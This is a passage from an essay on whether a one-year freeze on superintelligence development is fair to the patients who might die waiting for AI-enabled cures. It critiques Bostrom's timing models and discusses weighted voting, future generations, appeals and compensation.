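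This calculation assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, which is much too high for the next few years. That would be 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom uses this rate because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With the real rate, about 0.75 per cent, the formula gives 6 per cent instead of 19, and a risk that starts at 20 per cent justifies waiting roughly a decade instead of eight months. Most of his more complicated models start from the same rate, so they probably also make waiting look worse than it is.

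In those models, caring less about the distant future usually favours a longer wait, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better favours a shorter one. Bostrom also assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have a dangerous system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause at that point is at least 11 months in seven of his eight scenarios. So he might welcome a one-year freeze just before a superintelligence went into use, but think the same freeze wasteful years earlier.

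A year-long freeze may also be too short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that must keep the danger below a fixed ceiling while letting development finish by a deadline. In one scenario, researchers would need 35.5 months of learning to keep the danger below the ceiling once development resumed, but the deadline allows only 12. A freeze like that would make the patients wait a year without making AI safe enough.

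Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers would, makes the best delay even shorter. This is the most troubling part of his argument for supporters of the freeze. Most of the 65 million people who outvote the patients can easily wait a year, but a patient with ten months to live can't.

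### Why the argument does not settle who decides

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. For instance, people might conclude that an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one they needed. But readers can easily miss this disclaimer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

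In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

Commenting on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection. He thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's own wishes, as if a planner who cared only about welfare were choosing the date of the operation. People may also want their children to be happy, or the world to go on after they die. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. He added that he doesn't think existing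 people's interests are all that matters.

That reply is fair, but it means the paper supports the patients less than they might hope. The paper shows that delay has victims, whom supporters of a freeze should count. But it doesn't establish that those victims may accept a risk on everyone else's behalf, since building superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including people who feel well.

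### People who cannot vote

Children have more years to lose than anyone else, but they can't vote on the freeze. Suppose the country also has 25 million children, each with a stake of 2 to reflect those extra years, and their parents vote on their behalf, 65 to 35 in favour. With the patients' stake at 150, the freeze would now win with 52.4 per cent instead of losing narrowly. Leaving children out can therefore also determine the result. But a child's parents may disagree with each other, and some of the children are also patients.

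Many of the 100 million others will fall ill during the year and don't know it yet. They will vote as healthy people, though the freeze may matter as much to them as to the patients. A fair estimate of an ordinary voter's stake would include the chance that he will soon become a patient. If that chance is 1 in 100 and a patient's stake is 50, it adds half a point to his stake of 1.

If humanity survives, so many people could be born in the future that their stakes would outweigh those of everyone alive now, and whoever claimed to speak for them would win every vote. But these people will never exist if humanity dies out, and it is unclear whether preventing people from existing can wrong them. Bostrom leaves future people out of this paper, although much of his earlier work is about them.

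Giving future people an advocate without a vote avoids the worst of this. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review what they do but can't overrule them. A similar advocate could remind voters both that extinction would be permanent and that a freeze lasting generations would deprive people of cures.

### What the losing side can claim

If the freeze passes, up to 7,000 developers and 600,000 patients will have to live with a rule they voted against. The government will still have duties to them, and it can give them a hearing, reasons, an appeal, some compensation and a review.

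Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes three principles for making power acceptable to the people subject to it. Institutions that people already recognise as authoritative should make the rules. Ordinary people should be able to find the rules and understand the reasons for them. And anyone a decision affects should be able to challenge it, have someone impartial review it, and get a remedy if it was wrong. Abiri is writing about AI systems that govern people, for example by ranking what they read, but the principles also apply well to governments that restrict AI companies, because a developer under a freeze is also subject to someone else's power.

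Under these principles, the country's legislature should pass the freeze itself instead of leaving it to a new agency that few voters have heard of. It should publish a short statement explaining what danger it fears, why it chose a year, and what evidence would end the freeze early. The patients might reasonably ask why their deaths count for less than a catastrophe that may never happen, and the statement should give them a better answer than that the majority voted for the freeze.

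Cohen and Suzor argue that people can contest decisions about AI only if they can organise, power is divided, and they have independent sources of information. They mainly address decisions by AI companies, but applying their conditions to the freeze would also expose weaknesses. The developers work for a few companies with excellent lawyers, while the patients have hundreds of different diseases and may be too ill to campaign. The government could pay for a patients' advocate with access to the evidence on both risks and cures. The officials who enforce the freeze should not decide the appeals.

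An appeal would be most useful to developers of medical AI. A company that wanted to train a model to design antibiotics, for example, could ask a tribunal for an exemption and get a reasoned decision within 30 days. Abiri thinks an authority's silence should not count as a refusal. That is a good rule for someone who has lost a benefit, but treating silence as permission would be reckless if the model might be dangerous. If the tribunal missed its deadline, the case could go straight to a court.

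Exemptions could change the result of the weighted vote. If they preserved enough medical research to cut a patient's stake from 150 to 50, the freeze would win with 56.5 per cent instead of losing. They would need strict limits, though, because frontier models are general-purpose and companies would otherwise claim that their next models were medical.

An appeals process can also be a sham. Abiri cites survey research in China which found that people considered even online censorship more legitimate when it merely took the form of law, without rights or independent courts. A tribunal that rejected every application could therefore make the freeze look fairer without protecting anyone. The country could guard against this by publishing how many appeals succeed and why.

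Nozick's principle implies that the companies have a weak claim to compensation if their training runs were really dangerous. The patients have a much stronger claim, because they endangered nobody and are waiting for the sake of others. If the 100 million others each paid $100, the country would have $10 billion, or $10,000 for each patient. Spending the money on trials of existing treatments might help more. No sum would compensate a patient who died waiting, but the levy would at least test how seriously the majority takes the danger. If most of that majority would vote for the freeze but wouldn't pay $100 for it, they are asking the patients to give up a great deal for something they don't value much themselves.

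The freeze should end after a year unless voters renew it, but they could renew it every time. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that majority rule is not the same as democracy, partly because it can leave a persistent minority politically unequal. The patients could easily become such a minority, because even as some died and others fell ill each year, they would always be about 1 per cent of voters. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may find its own reasons to wait. Before a second vote, the government should therefore have to show what safety researchers learned during the year the patients gave up, and what the researchers could expect to learn from another.
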